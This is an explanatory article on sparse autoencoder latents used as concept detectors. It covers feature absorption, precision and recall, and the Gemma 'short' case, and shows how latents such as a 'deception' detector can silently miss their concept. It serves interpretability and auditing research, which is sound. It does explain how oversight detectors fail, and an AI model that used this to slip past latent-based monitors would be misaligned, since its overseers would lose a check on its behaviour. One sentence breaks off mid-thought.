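# Silent false negatives when sparse autoencoder latents are used as concept detectors

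## How a latent becomes a concept detector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that splits a language model's internal state into many units, called latents. Researchers label each latent with the concept it seems to track. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B that looks like a detector for words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", and nothing in the SAE's output indicates the miss.

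Misses like this matter because people now use latents to detect concepts. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses them to classify toxic text in several languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, mentions auditors who rely on public directories of labelled latents, and imagines a researcher who trusts one labelled "deception" or "violent content". Anyone who concludes that there was no deception because the "deception" latent stayed off is assuming that it fires on nearly every instance of deception. The usual checks on a latent give little evidence about whether it does.

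### What an SAE computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries in the models that *Qwen-Scope* covers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The field's working hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors. The vector for "short" would then be the sum of some amount of a "starts with S" direction, some amount of a direction for small length, and amounts of other directions. A model can represent more concepts than its vectors have entries if these directions overlap a little.

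An SAE tries to recover the parts from the sum. It does so in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the activation vector, f is the list of latent activations, and â is the SAE's reconstruction of a. Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one latent. The SAE takes the dot product of a with that row, adds the latent's bias from b_enc, and applies σ, which in the simplest version is ReLU and turns negative results into zero. A latent therefore fires when the activation vector lies far enough along its encoder direction. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent. The latent adds this direction, multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction, so a latent that is off adds nothing. Training adjusts the two directions separately, so the direction that determines when a latent fires can differ from the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

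Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, minimised the following quantity, averaged over tokens:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

with d_i for the decoder direction of latent i. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on activity, and the constant λ sets how heavy the charge is. The effect is to favour reconstructions that use few latents. No human labels enter into this. If a latent lines up with a concept that people have a word for, that is a welcome by-product, and nothing in the training objective guarantees that the match is complete.

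An SAE's width is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million, all with an L0 below 300. More recent public releases are mostly narrower. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have widths from 32,000 to 128,000 and allow 50 or 100 active latents per token. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, for Google's current suite, lists widths from 16,000 to 1 million and target L0 values from 10–20 at the lowest setting to 60–150 at the highest.

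These newer SAEs also replace the plain ReLU. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it. The Qwen SAEs use a Top-k rule, which keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Under Top-k, a latent can be off just because k others had larger activations on the same token.

### Labels and thresholds

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents or more, too many to read through by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline to label latents automatically, and its steps are typical. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they collect 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each and mark which tokens it fired on and how strongly. A second language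 model reads these examples and writes a short description of what they have in common, which becomes the latent's label. The team estimates that labeling a million latents this way costs about $200.

One can also start from the concept. *Qwen-Scope* describes a contrastive method that runs texts with the property and texts without it through the SAE, then picks the latents whose average activation differs most between the two sets.

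Then someone has to choose a threshold. The simplest choice is zero, so that any activation counts as firing. Karne does this, and points out that in a JumpReLU SAE a nonzero activation has already passed the latent's learned threshold. A higher threshold makes a larger share of the firings correct. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script in a small one-layer model, and found that 81% of the tokens on which it fired at all were Arabic. The share was 25% among its weakest firings and 98% above an activation of 5. With a threshold of 5, few of the detections would be wrong, but the user would lose every correct firing below that level.

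Finally, the user takes the latent firing to mean that the concept is present, and often takes the latent not firing to mean that the concept is absent. Only the first inference has been tested at all by this point.

### Precision, recall and what activating examples can show

Suppose someone runs a "starts with S" latent over 10,000 tokens, 500 of which start with S. The counts in this example are invented.

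| | Latent fires | Latent stays off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token starts with S | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) |
| Token does not start with S | 20 (false positives) | 9,480 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 400 out of 420, or 95%. Recall is the share of tokens with the concept that make the latent fire, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.87 in this example. (The real latent that stays off on "short" has an F1 of 0.81.) Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts because a detector that never fired would still reach 95%, close to this latent's 98.8%.

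Activating examples make up the left-hand column of the table. Someone who inspects all 420 firings finds that 400 are right and 20 are wrong, which gives the precision. If the text had contained 2,000 tokens starting with S and the latent had still fired on only the same 400 of them, the inspection would give the same result, but recall would drop to 20%. Inspecting more activating examples would not reveal the difference. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) similarly point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that activating examples show what a latent does but not what it fails to do.

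*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits every picture on which the unit fires, but as an animal detector the unit misses half the animals. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested 18 measures of label quality by making the concept labels deliberately too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score dropped. Five measures passed, including F1, but rating only the highly activating inputs did not.

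The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Oikarinen and colleagues call the quantity that this kind of rating measures "recall", because they ask how well the label predicts the unit. When a latent is used to detect the concept, the same fraction is precision. Anthropic's researchers call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity", although statisticians normally use specificity for the share of true negatives among all negatives.

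Labelling pipelines contain a partial safeguard. Paulo and colleagues score each label by giving it to a language model and asking which of 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts should make the latent fire. A non-activating context that plainly fits the label would lower the label's score. But most concepts are rare in ordinary text (Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data), so 100 non-activating contexts will include few or no instances of the concept unless someone chooses contexts that contain it.

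A latent's recall is measured against its label, so it depends on how broad the label is. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be concise and to fit those examples, but fail to cover the weaker ones. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activations can be too broad. A label that is too narrow makes legitimate firings look like false positives, while one that is too broad creates false negatives. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of an overly broad label in which the label, rather than the SAE, was at fault. The latent's public label described web development instructions, but texts written to match it produced no activation because the latent responded to something much narrower, code in the Dart programming language.

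Other labels name the right concept but omit the range of inputs over which they hold. Karne took latents whose labels described a topic or meaning and tested them on translations and English rewordings of the same sentences. The latents missed the meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and nothing in their labels indicated this.

### Probes as a point of comparison

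Checking whether a latent has missed a concept requires another way to tell that the concept was present. Sometimes the text is enough, as when the concept is a word's first letter. But the text alone does not show whether the model's activations carry the concept in a usable form, so researchers use probes to test this.

A dense probe is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on the full activation vectors of labelled examples. It learns one weight per entry, and its score is the weighted sum of all entries plus a constant. In effect, it learns a concept direction and measures how far each activation vector extends along it. A k-sparse probe is also a linear classifier, but it uses only k of the SAE's latents. To select them, Chanin and colleagues first train a logistic regression on all latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They then keep the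 k latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone, for k from 1 to 15. With k = 1, the probe has a single input, so it is essentially a single-latent detector with a threshold tuned on labelled data.

The dense probe and the chosen latent start from the same activation vector. If the probe detects the concept and the latent stays off, the vector contained the information but the latent missed it. For example, the dense probe correctly classifies "short" as starting with S, and the model can spell the word, but the latent stays off.

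Dense probes need labelled examples of the concept in advance, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels. This difference explains much of the interest in latents.

### Why the miss is silent

An SAE can miss a concept and still reconstruct the activation vector perfectly, so the reconstruction error may not reveal the miss. Suppose the activation vector for the word "short" is a = s + w, where s is the "starts with S" direction and w is whatever else is particular to the word. One SAE could reconstruct it with two latents, one adding s and the other adding w. Another could leave the "starts with S" latent inactive and use a single latent for the word "short", whose decoder direction is s + w. Both produce â = s + w, with zero reconstruction error. The second SAE's output still contains the concept's direction, but a person reading its list of active latents would find only the one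 for "short" and none for the first letter.

The zero itself doesn't reveal the error either, because it looks the same as the thousands of correct zeros around it. The SAE with the missed word has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so more than 99% of its latents are off on an average token.

When a latent misses a concept and no other active latent supplies the missing direction, that direction ends up in the reconstruction error. In practice, this is little help in detecting the miss, because the error is unlabeled and too large for one absent concept to stand out. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

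*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many latents that were active on the noun alone. The active latents therefore don't work as a checklist of properties, in which a more detailed phrase would keep all the properties of the simpler one and add some. Several mechanisms could produce this effect, and the finding does not identify the cause.

### Anthropic's early observations

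Bricken and colleagues noticed low recall in 2023, in the work that did much to popularise SAEs. Their Arabic-script latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those five places. They described such gaps in a main latent as rare and often explained by the activity of another. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and a computed score for Arabic script was 0.74. The equivalent correlation was 0.55 for a Hebrew latent and 0.38 for one that tracked base64, a way of writing binary data as text, though they attributed most of the base64 shortfall to a score that was too broad. They focused on precision because the worry at the time was about units that respond to several unrelated things, which high precision rules out.

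The same emphasis led to a rather awkward result a year later. Templeton and colleagues had showcased four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations of each, and the strong activations consistently fitted the labels. That July, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) tested recall. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 text snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept. A latent counted as detecting the concept if it fired anywhere in a snippet's 128 tokens, which is a generous criterion.

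The bridge was too rare to test. The other three latents were mostly inactive, even on snippets that the raters judged highly relevant. The brain-science latent did not fire on a passage about axon growth in the central nervous system, rated 10 for relevance, and the tourism latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

Turner and colleagues also ranked every latent in the dictionary by how many of the top-rated snippets it fired on. The showcase latents ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, well below the best. The best latent for tourist attractions, which responds to accounts of their history, fired on every snippet rated 9 or higher. The best one for brain sciences seemed to track descriptions of experiments on human subjects, a different but overlapping concept. As in 2023, other latents fired on some of the examples the original latent missed. For instance, one that fires close to the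 word "brain" was often active where the original was not. But even with many latents together, the researchers could not account for all clear instances of a concept, and they asked readers to treat the results as something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

I would not read these numbers as a measurement of absorption,

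## How a specific latent switches the general one off

In feature absorption, a general latent stays off on some inputs that have its concept, and a more specific latent fires there and adds the general concept's direction instead. The SAE described above, which reconstructs "short" with a single latent, is an example. The general latent loses recall, but the SAE achieves a slightly lower training loss, for reasons that an example with two features can show.

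### The smallest case

In this literature, a feature is the direction that represents a concept in the model's activations, and a latent may or may not match one. Below, f stands for a feature's direction and z for a latent's activation. Suppose the general feature f₀ and the specific feature f₁ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The general feature is present in 25% of inputs. The specific feature is present in 5%, and only where the general one is too, just as every "short" starts with S. So 75% of inputs are the zero vector, 20% are f₀, and 5% are f₀ + f₁.

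Most people would hope for an SAE with one latent per feature, where the first latent has f₀ as both its encoder and decoder direction and the second has f₁ as both. On the input x = f₀ + f₁, each latent fires with activation 1 and the reconstruction is exact. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations (the L1), which is 2 here.

The second latent could instead have the decoder direction (f₀ + f₁)/√2, which also has length 1 but points halfway between the two features. If it fires at √2, or about 1.41, it reconstructs x on its own, and the L1 is 1.41 instead of 2. The diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides by the same proportion.

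The general latent must now be off on x, or the reconstruction would contain f₀ twice. It must still fire on f₀ alone, because nothing else reconstructs that input. An encoder direction of f₀ − f₁ does both:

on f₀: (f₀ − f₁) · f₀ = 1 − 0 = 1

on f₀ + f₁: (f₀ − f₁) · (f₀ + f₁) = 1 − 1 = 0

The specific latent can use the encoder direction √2 f₁, which gives 0 on f₀ and 1.41 on f₀ + f₁. The two SAEs then compare as follows, where z₀ is the general latent and z₁ is the specific one.

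| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents: z₀, z₁ | L1 | Absorption: z₀, z₁ | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither feature | 75% | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| f₀ | 20% | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| f₀ + f₁ | 5% | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reconstruct every input perfectly. The average L1 is 0.30 with separate latents and 0.27 with absorption, so the training objective favours absorption.

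As a detector of the general concept, the absorbing SAE's first latent has perfect precision and 80% recall, because it fires on 20 of every 25 inputs that have the concept. Its recall is 0% on the inputs that also have the specific feature and 100% on the rest, so the 80% average doesn't describe the chance of detection in either group. If a text contains five instances of the concept and all are of the specific kind, the latent never fires, whereas it would fire at least once with a probability of 99.97% if each instance had an independent 20% chance of being missed.

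High overall recall doesn't rule out such a gap either. If the specific feature were present in only 0.25% of inputs, overall recall would be 99%, but recall on those inputs would still be zero. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) measures the gap in this kind of model as the share of the general feature's energy (its mean squared activation) that falls on inputs with the specific feature. Because the general feature always has strength 1 in the original example, this equals the share of instances that the latent misses, which is 0.05/0.25, or 20%.

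### How a latent can add one direction and detect another

A commenter on Chanin and colleagues' online summary of their work asked how the "starts with S" latent could stay off on "snake", since the vector for "snake" presumably contains the "starts with S" direction. Joseph Bloom, one of the researchers, said he didn't know but offered some hypotheses. The vector for "snake" also has a component separate from its first letter, and an encoder direction can subtract that component. Because training adjusts the encoder and decoder separately, a latent can detect "starts with S, but is not snake" while adding plain "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

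The encoder f₀ − f₁ in the example does this. If the general latent had to use its decoder direction f₀ as its encoder direction too, it would compute f₀ · (f₀ + f₁) = 1 and, without a further threshold, would fire on both kinds of input. Because the encoder and decoder directions can differ, the general latent's decoder direction is still f₀, so comparing it with the direction of a trained probe gives a perfect match and doesn't reveal the gap.

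Chanin and colleagues prove a version of the argument that covers partial absorption. They vary δ from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), setting the general latent's encoder direction to f₀ − δf₁ and the specific latent's decoder direction to f₁ + δf₀. Reconstruction is exact at every value of δ, and the L1 on inputs with both features is 2 − δ. Increasing δ therefore always lowers the loss, so training can reach full absorption without passing through a worse solution.

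Their L1 falls to 1, below the 1.41 in the table, because the specific latent's decoder direction grows longer than 1 and their formula doesn't penalize the extra length. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that an SAE can reduce its L1 without changing what it reconstructs, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match. In practice, developers either fix the length at 1 or multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Under the second rule, the penalty becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which is 2 without absorption, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. It still falls continuously as δ increases, so the proof's conclusion holds.

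### What training finds

The algebra shows that absorption gives a lower loss, but not that training will find that solution. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does, using synthetic data with the same rates as the example. They made four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such vectors.

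When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, still in 5% of inputs overall. The new SAE's general latent kept feature 0 as its decoder direction but fired only when feature 1 was absent. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of features 0 and 1. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

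Neither rarity nor a shortage of latents can explain the gap, because Feature 1 was equally rare in both runs and the SAE had enough latents for all the features in both. The penalty on activity was very small (λ = 0.00003), but when both solutions reconstruct perfectly, even a tiny penalty is enough to favour the one with less activity.

Other ways of enforcing sparsity also favor absorption. The JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues are trained with a fixed penalty for each active latent, however strongly it fires. On an input with both features, absorption halves that penalty. A Top-k SAE has no such penalty but limits the number of active latents, so merging two features into one latent leaves another free to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a Top-k variant that applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs. Their synthetic data had 12 features,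 of which slightly more than two were present on average, and the limit was an average of two latents per input. The pair of nested features again showed clear absorption.

The result holds even though real features aren't exactly at right angles. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the underlying optimisation problem without assuming a particular encoder. In an optimal solution, no latent fires only when another latent is active, whatever the angle between their directions, unless the two directions coincide. If a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent both fired on every labrador, the "labrador" latent would break this rule. Absorption avoids this by making the two latents mutually exclusive, so the "dog" latent comes to mean "dog, but none of the breeds that have their own latent".

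Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents of an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke the rule on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. The rule therefore describes how an SAE fits its training text, and two latents that never overlap completely on that text may do so on other text.

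All this suggests that better training alone won't remove the gaps. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It proves that nested concepts create solutions with absorption, and that training can settle in them.

A specific feature can absorb the general direction only if it has its own latent. An SAE with 16,000 latents can't devote one to every word, so the misses would probably occur mostly at common words. If so, a general latent would tend to miss familiar instances of its concept and catch obscure ones, the opposite of what most people would expect from a weak detector. Bloom predicted that frequency would have a strong effect but thought the question needed more work. The team had also seen absorption at rarer words, for instance where a latent for a common word also fired on its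 translation.

### The word "short"

The real case that Chanin and colleagues examined most closely is a miss on the word "short". The SAE is for layer 3 and comes from *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In a prompt with a series of words beginning with S, its "starts with S" latent, number 6510, fired on all of them except "short". On that word, latent 1085 fired, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

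A general latent that is off while a specific one is on looks like absorption, but several other explanations are possible. The dense probe correctly identifies the first letter of "short" from the model's activation vector, which rules out the explanation that the vector lacks this information.

Although latent 6510 is off on "short", the SAE's reconstruction of the word contains about as much of the "starts with S" direction as its reconstruction of other S words. That direction comes through latent 1085, whose label doesn't mention the first letter. The researchers compared latent 1085's decoder direction with the direction of the "starts with S" probe using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly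 as latent 6510 usually fires on other words, so their contributions are roughly the same.

With a cosine of 0.12, only 1.4% (0.12²) of the decoder direction's squared length lies along the probe direction, so the overlap might be incidental and have no effect on what the model does. To test this, the researchers ran an ablation, in which they switched off one latent at a time and measured how the model's answer changed. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by "short", and recorded the logit (the model's raw score) for S minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that the model behaved exactly as usual until they removed a latent.

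Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. Chanin and colleagues put it above 6 logits, and the effect of every other latent well below 0.5. A difference of 6 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 400. This rules out the possibility that latent 1085 is merely active while another latent supplies the letter.

The first ablation doesn't show which part of latent 1085 affects the spelling. The latent carries a lot of information about the word "short", and the model could in principle use that to look up the word's spelling. In that case, the latent's overlap with the probe direction would be irrelevant. To test this, the researchers subtracted from the latent's decoder direction d its component along the probe direction p, then repeated the ablation with the remainder, d − (d · p)p. The large effect disappeared. The 1.4% along the probe direction therefore accounts for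 the latent's influence on the spelling, while the other 98.6%, which presumably includes most of what is specific to "short", contributes very little.

Together these steps are strong evidence that latent 1085 has absorbed the "starts with S" direction on this word. They don't show why latent 6510 is off. Its encoder might subtract something specific to "short" that cancels the letter's contribution, as f₀ − f₁ does in the example. Or the encoder's result might be positive but below the latent's JumpReLU threshold, which would also make the output zero.

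The language model represents the first letter of "short" and uses it, so the miss is not evidence of a fault in the model. Bloom described the work as about "how SAEs obscure how models work", and elsewhere called the problem measurement error in the SAE method. Measurement error is the right way to think of the miss when the latent is used as a detector, because the latent was zero while the model was using the concept.

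"Short" is a convenient example because the specific concept lies entirely within the general one. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every SAE they tested, but the absorbing latents don't always follow this pattern. Bloom mentioned a latent for "assistance" that also fires weakly on "help", and that absorbed both the letters A and H. Its concept isn't a subcategory of words starting with either letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that absorbing latents generally overlap with the general concept instead of lying inside it.

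### When the general latent fires weakly

The general latent can also fire on the shared inputs much more weakly than usual, instead of switching off completely. This is called partial absorption.

A merged latent combines features in fixed proportions. Bloom gave the example of a "snake" latent that is 80% "snake" and 20% "starts with S", on an input that needs 75% and 25%. The merged latent can't produce that mixture by itself, so the SAE might also fire the "starts with S" latent weakly to make up the difference.

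Chanin and colleagues then reproduced this with synthetic data. They repeated the four-feature experiment but let the strength of the general feature vary around 1. The resulting SAE gave these activations:

| Strength of f₀ | Strength of f₁ | General latent | Specific latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

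The numbers fit the explanation closely. If the specific latent's decoder direction is about 0.61 f₀ + 0.79 f₁, then at an activation of 1.27 it supplies all of f₁ and about 0.78 of f₀. When the general feature has a strength of 1.00, the general latent adds the missing 0.22. At 0.90 it adds 0.12. At 0.75 the specific latent already supplies slightly too much f₀, and the general latent turns off because it can't have the negative activation needed to correct this. While the specific latent is active, the general latent's activation in effect measures only the part of f₀ that the specific latent doesn't supply.

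With both features at full strength, this solution has an L1 of 1.49, which is still lower than the 2 for separate latents but higher than the 1.41 for a complete merger.

Whether partial absorption causes a miss depends on the threshold. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the general latent in the table detects the concept at strengths of 1.00 and 0.90 and misses it at 0.75. With a threshold of 0.15 it also misses 0.90, and with 0.25 it misses all three. A threshold of 0.25 would still look cautious to someone who had seen only inputs without the specific feature, where the latent's activation is around 1. People raise thresholds to remove false positives, as with the Arabic-script latent whose weakest firings were mostly wrong. Under partial absorption, raising the threshold can also turn weak but correct firings into misses on exactly the inputs that have the specific feature.

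This can happen even when the features aren't strictly nested. In another run, Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature occur without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00. This milder reduction would still leave the general feature detectable at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.7.

In JumpReLU SAEs, some of this thresholding happens during training. The penalty for an active latent is the same at 0.22 as at 1.00, so it is larger relative to the error reduction from a weak correction. If everything else stays fixed, adding a missing amount c of the general feature reduces the squared error by c², which lowers the total loss only if c² exceeds the penalty λ. For a correction of 0.22, λ must be below about 0.05. One would therefore expect these SAEs to drop small corrections and leave the general latent fully off. However,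 they don't drop all of them. Chanin and colleagues also saw partial absorption in the Gemma SAEs, where the general and absorbing latents both fired and both affected the model's spelling.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, report that partial absorption is common, and that several absorbing latents often share the work. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved one or both of these patterns. Their absorption score therefore doesn't require the general latent to be off. Where the dense probe detects the letter and the main latents supply less of its direction than the model's own vector contains, the score is

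A / (A + M)

where A is the amount of the probe direction that the absorbing latents add and M is the amount that the main latents for the letter add. It is 0 on inputs that don't meet these conditions, and the final figure is an average over all inputs that the probe classifies correctly.

This is a sensible measure of how an SAE distributes a concept over its latents, but it is not a miss rate. In the second row of the table above, the absorbing latent supplies 0.78 of the general feature and the general latent 0.22, so the score is 0.78 even though a detector with a threshold of zero classifies the input correctly. Chanin and colleagues' own measure counts absorption only when the main latents are completely off, and they recommend this requirement to anyone interested in latents as classifiers. The requirement suits a detector with a threshold of zero, but a detector with a higher threshold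 will also miss some inputs on which the general latent fires weakly, and the stricter measure does not count these misses.

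## Which misses are absorption and which have another cause

Showing that absorption caused the miss on "short" required a dense probe and two ablations. Most studies of how well latents detect concepts count misses without tracing their causes, so they don't show what share of them absorption causes. The few studies that also look at what else fires when a latent stays off find that absorption explains most misses in some SAEs and very few in others.

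### How often latents miss their concepts

Chanin and colleagues measured precision and recall on first letters across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the direction of the letter's dense probe. Choosing the latent with a one-latent sparse probe gave nearly the same results. No SAE matched the dense probe. The latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0.

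A first-letter latent from a low-L0 SAE would therefore look reliable if judged only by the examples that activate it, while missing a large share of the tokens that start with its letter. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and about 50–100 in layers 13–25. But the best L0 differed between letters, and the lowest L0 was best for rare letters such as Z.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, by Chenhao Zhang and colleagues, shows what changes inside an SAE as L0 rises. They took the 168,964 tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, ran them through 36 SAEs from Karvonen and colleagues' collection, and recorded which tokens made each latent fire. The table gives averages over the 26 letters for three Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents. A latent counts as specific if it is not one of the general ones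 and at least half of its tokens are in the letter.

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision of the general latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the general latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Chance that a general latent fires when a specific one does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a specific latent fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Number of letters on which the general latent fires for at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

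At an L0 of 40, specific latents often fire where the general latent is off. At 160, the general latent nearly always fires alongside them. At 640, it fires on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it no longer detects one particular letter. Raising L0 removes misses by making latents fire on more tokens, but this also adds false positives.

In a real language model, nobody knows for certain which concepts an activation vector contains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by building artificial vectors from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, where a specific feature can occur only when the general one above it does. They trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 latents each, paired each latent with the feature closest to its decoder direction, and tested whether the latent fired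 when that feature was present.

Recall again rose with L0 and precision fell. The best design reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Dense probes for the 4,096 most common features had a mean F1 of 0.974 and a recall of 0.968, so the vectors contained nearly all the information needed. The comparison favours the probes a little, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold but used a threshold of zero for every latent. It also favours the SAEs in one way, because the 0.88 is an average over latents, and 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the features. Someone looking for a particular concept's latent will often find that there isn't one, and the average excludes those cases.

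### Latents that miss texts like their own examples

Tian and colleagues start from the latent instead of the concept. For each latent, they collect 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of text, with 10 tokens of context on each side. They then give GPT-4.1-mini these examples, without the latent's label, and have it write 10 similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. An inaccurate label can't cause a low score because the method doesn't use the label.

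The study sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million latents and an L0 of 107. It excluded latents that had too few activating examples or that stayed off on more than a tenth of their own examples when the context was cut to 10 tokens. Most of the remaining 2,061 scored well. But among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 in a standard automatic test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or lower.

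Each latent was tested on only ten texts, so chance probably accounts for some of the 82. A latent that really fires on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time. It would score 0.2 or lower less than 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

The misses behind the low scores are mostly real, rather than the result of poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. Human annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. The texts included 62 generated ones that had failed to activate the latent. The annotators rated 79% of these 62 as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating examples, and rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

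Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million. It rose slightly with L0. Tian and colleagues found the same decline with width in smaller SAEs of seven designs.

Absorption is a plausible cause, because Karvonen and colleagues found that it also gets worse with width and lessens at higher L0. Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, but they did not check which other latents fired on the missed texts. Absorption may not be the whole explanation. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, it rose only slightly with width in Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that progressively larger groups of latents must each reconstruct the input on their own. Yet the sensitivity of these SAEs also fell.

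Measuring sensitivity can also fail to reveal absorption. If a latent never fires on one kind of input, that kind is absent from its activating examples, and a language model imitating those examples is unlikely to generate it. The latent could therefore have near-perfect sensitivity and still miss every input of that kind.

### Counting absorbed misses

Before attributing a miss to absorption, Chanin and colleagues make sure they have all the general latents for the letter, since there can be more than one. In an SAE for layer 0, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase l and latent 7657 on tokens starting with an uppercase L. They cover the letter only together, and both are easy to find and label. The researchers call this feature splitting. They detect it by adding latents to a sparse probe one at a time and counting each further latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 as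 another general latent.

They then look for tokens on which all the general latents are off but the dense probe is right. For each of these tokens, they use a gradient-based approximation of ablation to estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's spelling. They count the miss as absorption if the most influential latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its estimated contribution is at least 1 logit larger than the next latent's.

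Chanin and colleagues call the resulting count conservative. It leaves out all cases where a general latent still fires weakly. It also leaves out misses where several latents share the absorbed direction, because the strongest might not lead the others by a full logit. The count stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating a latent at the original word no longer changes the answer.

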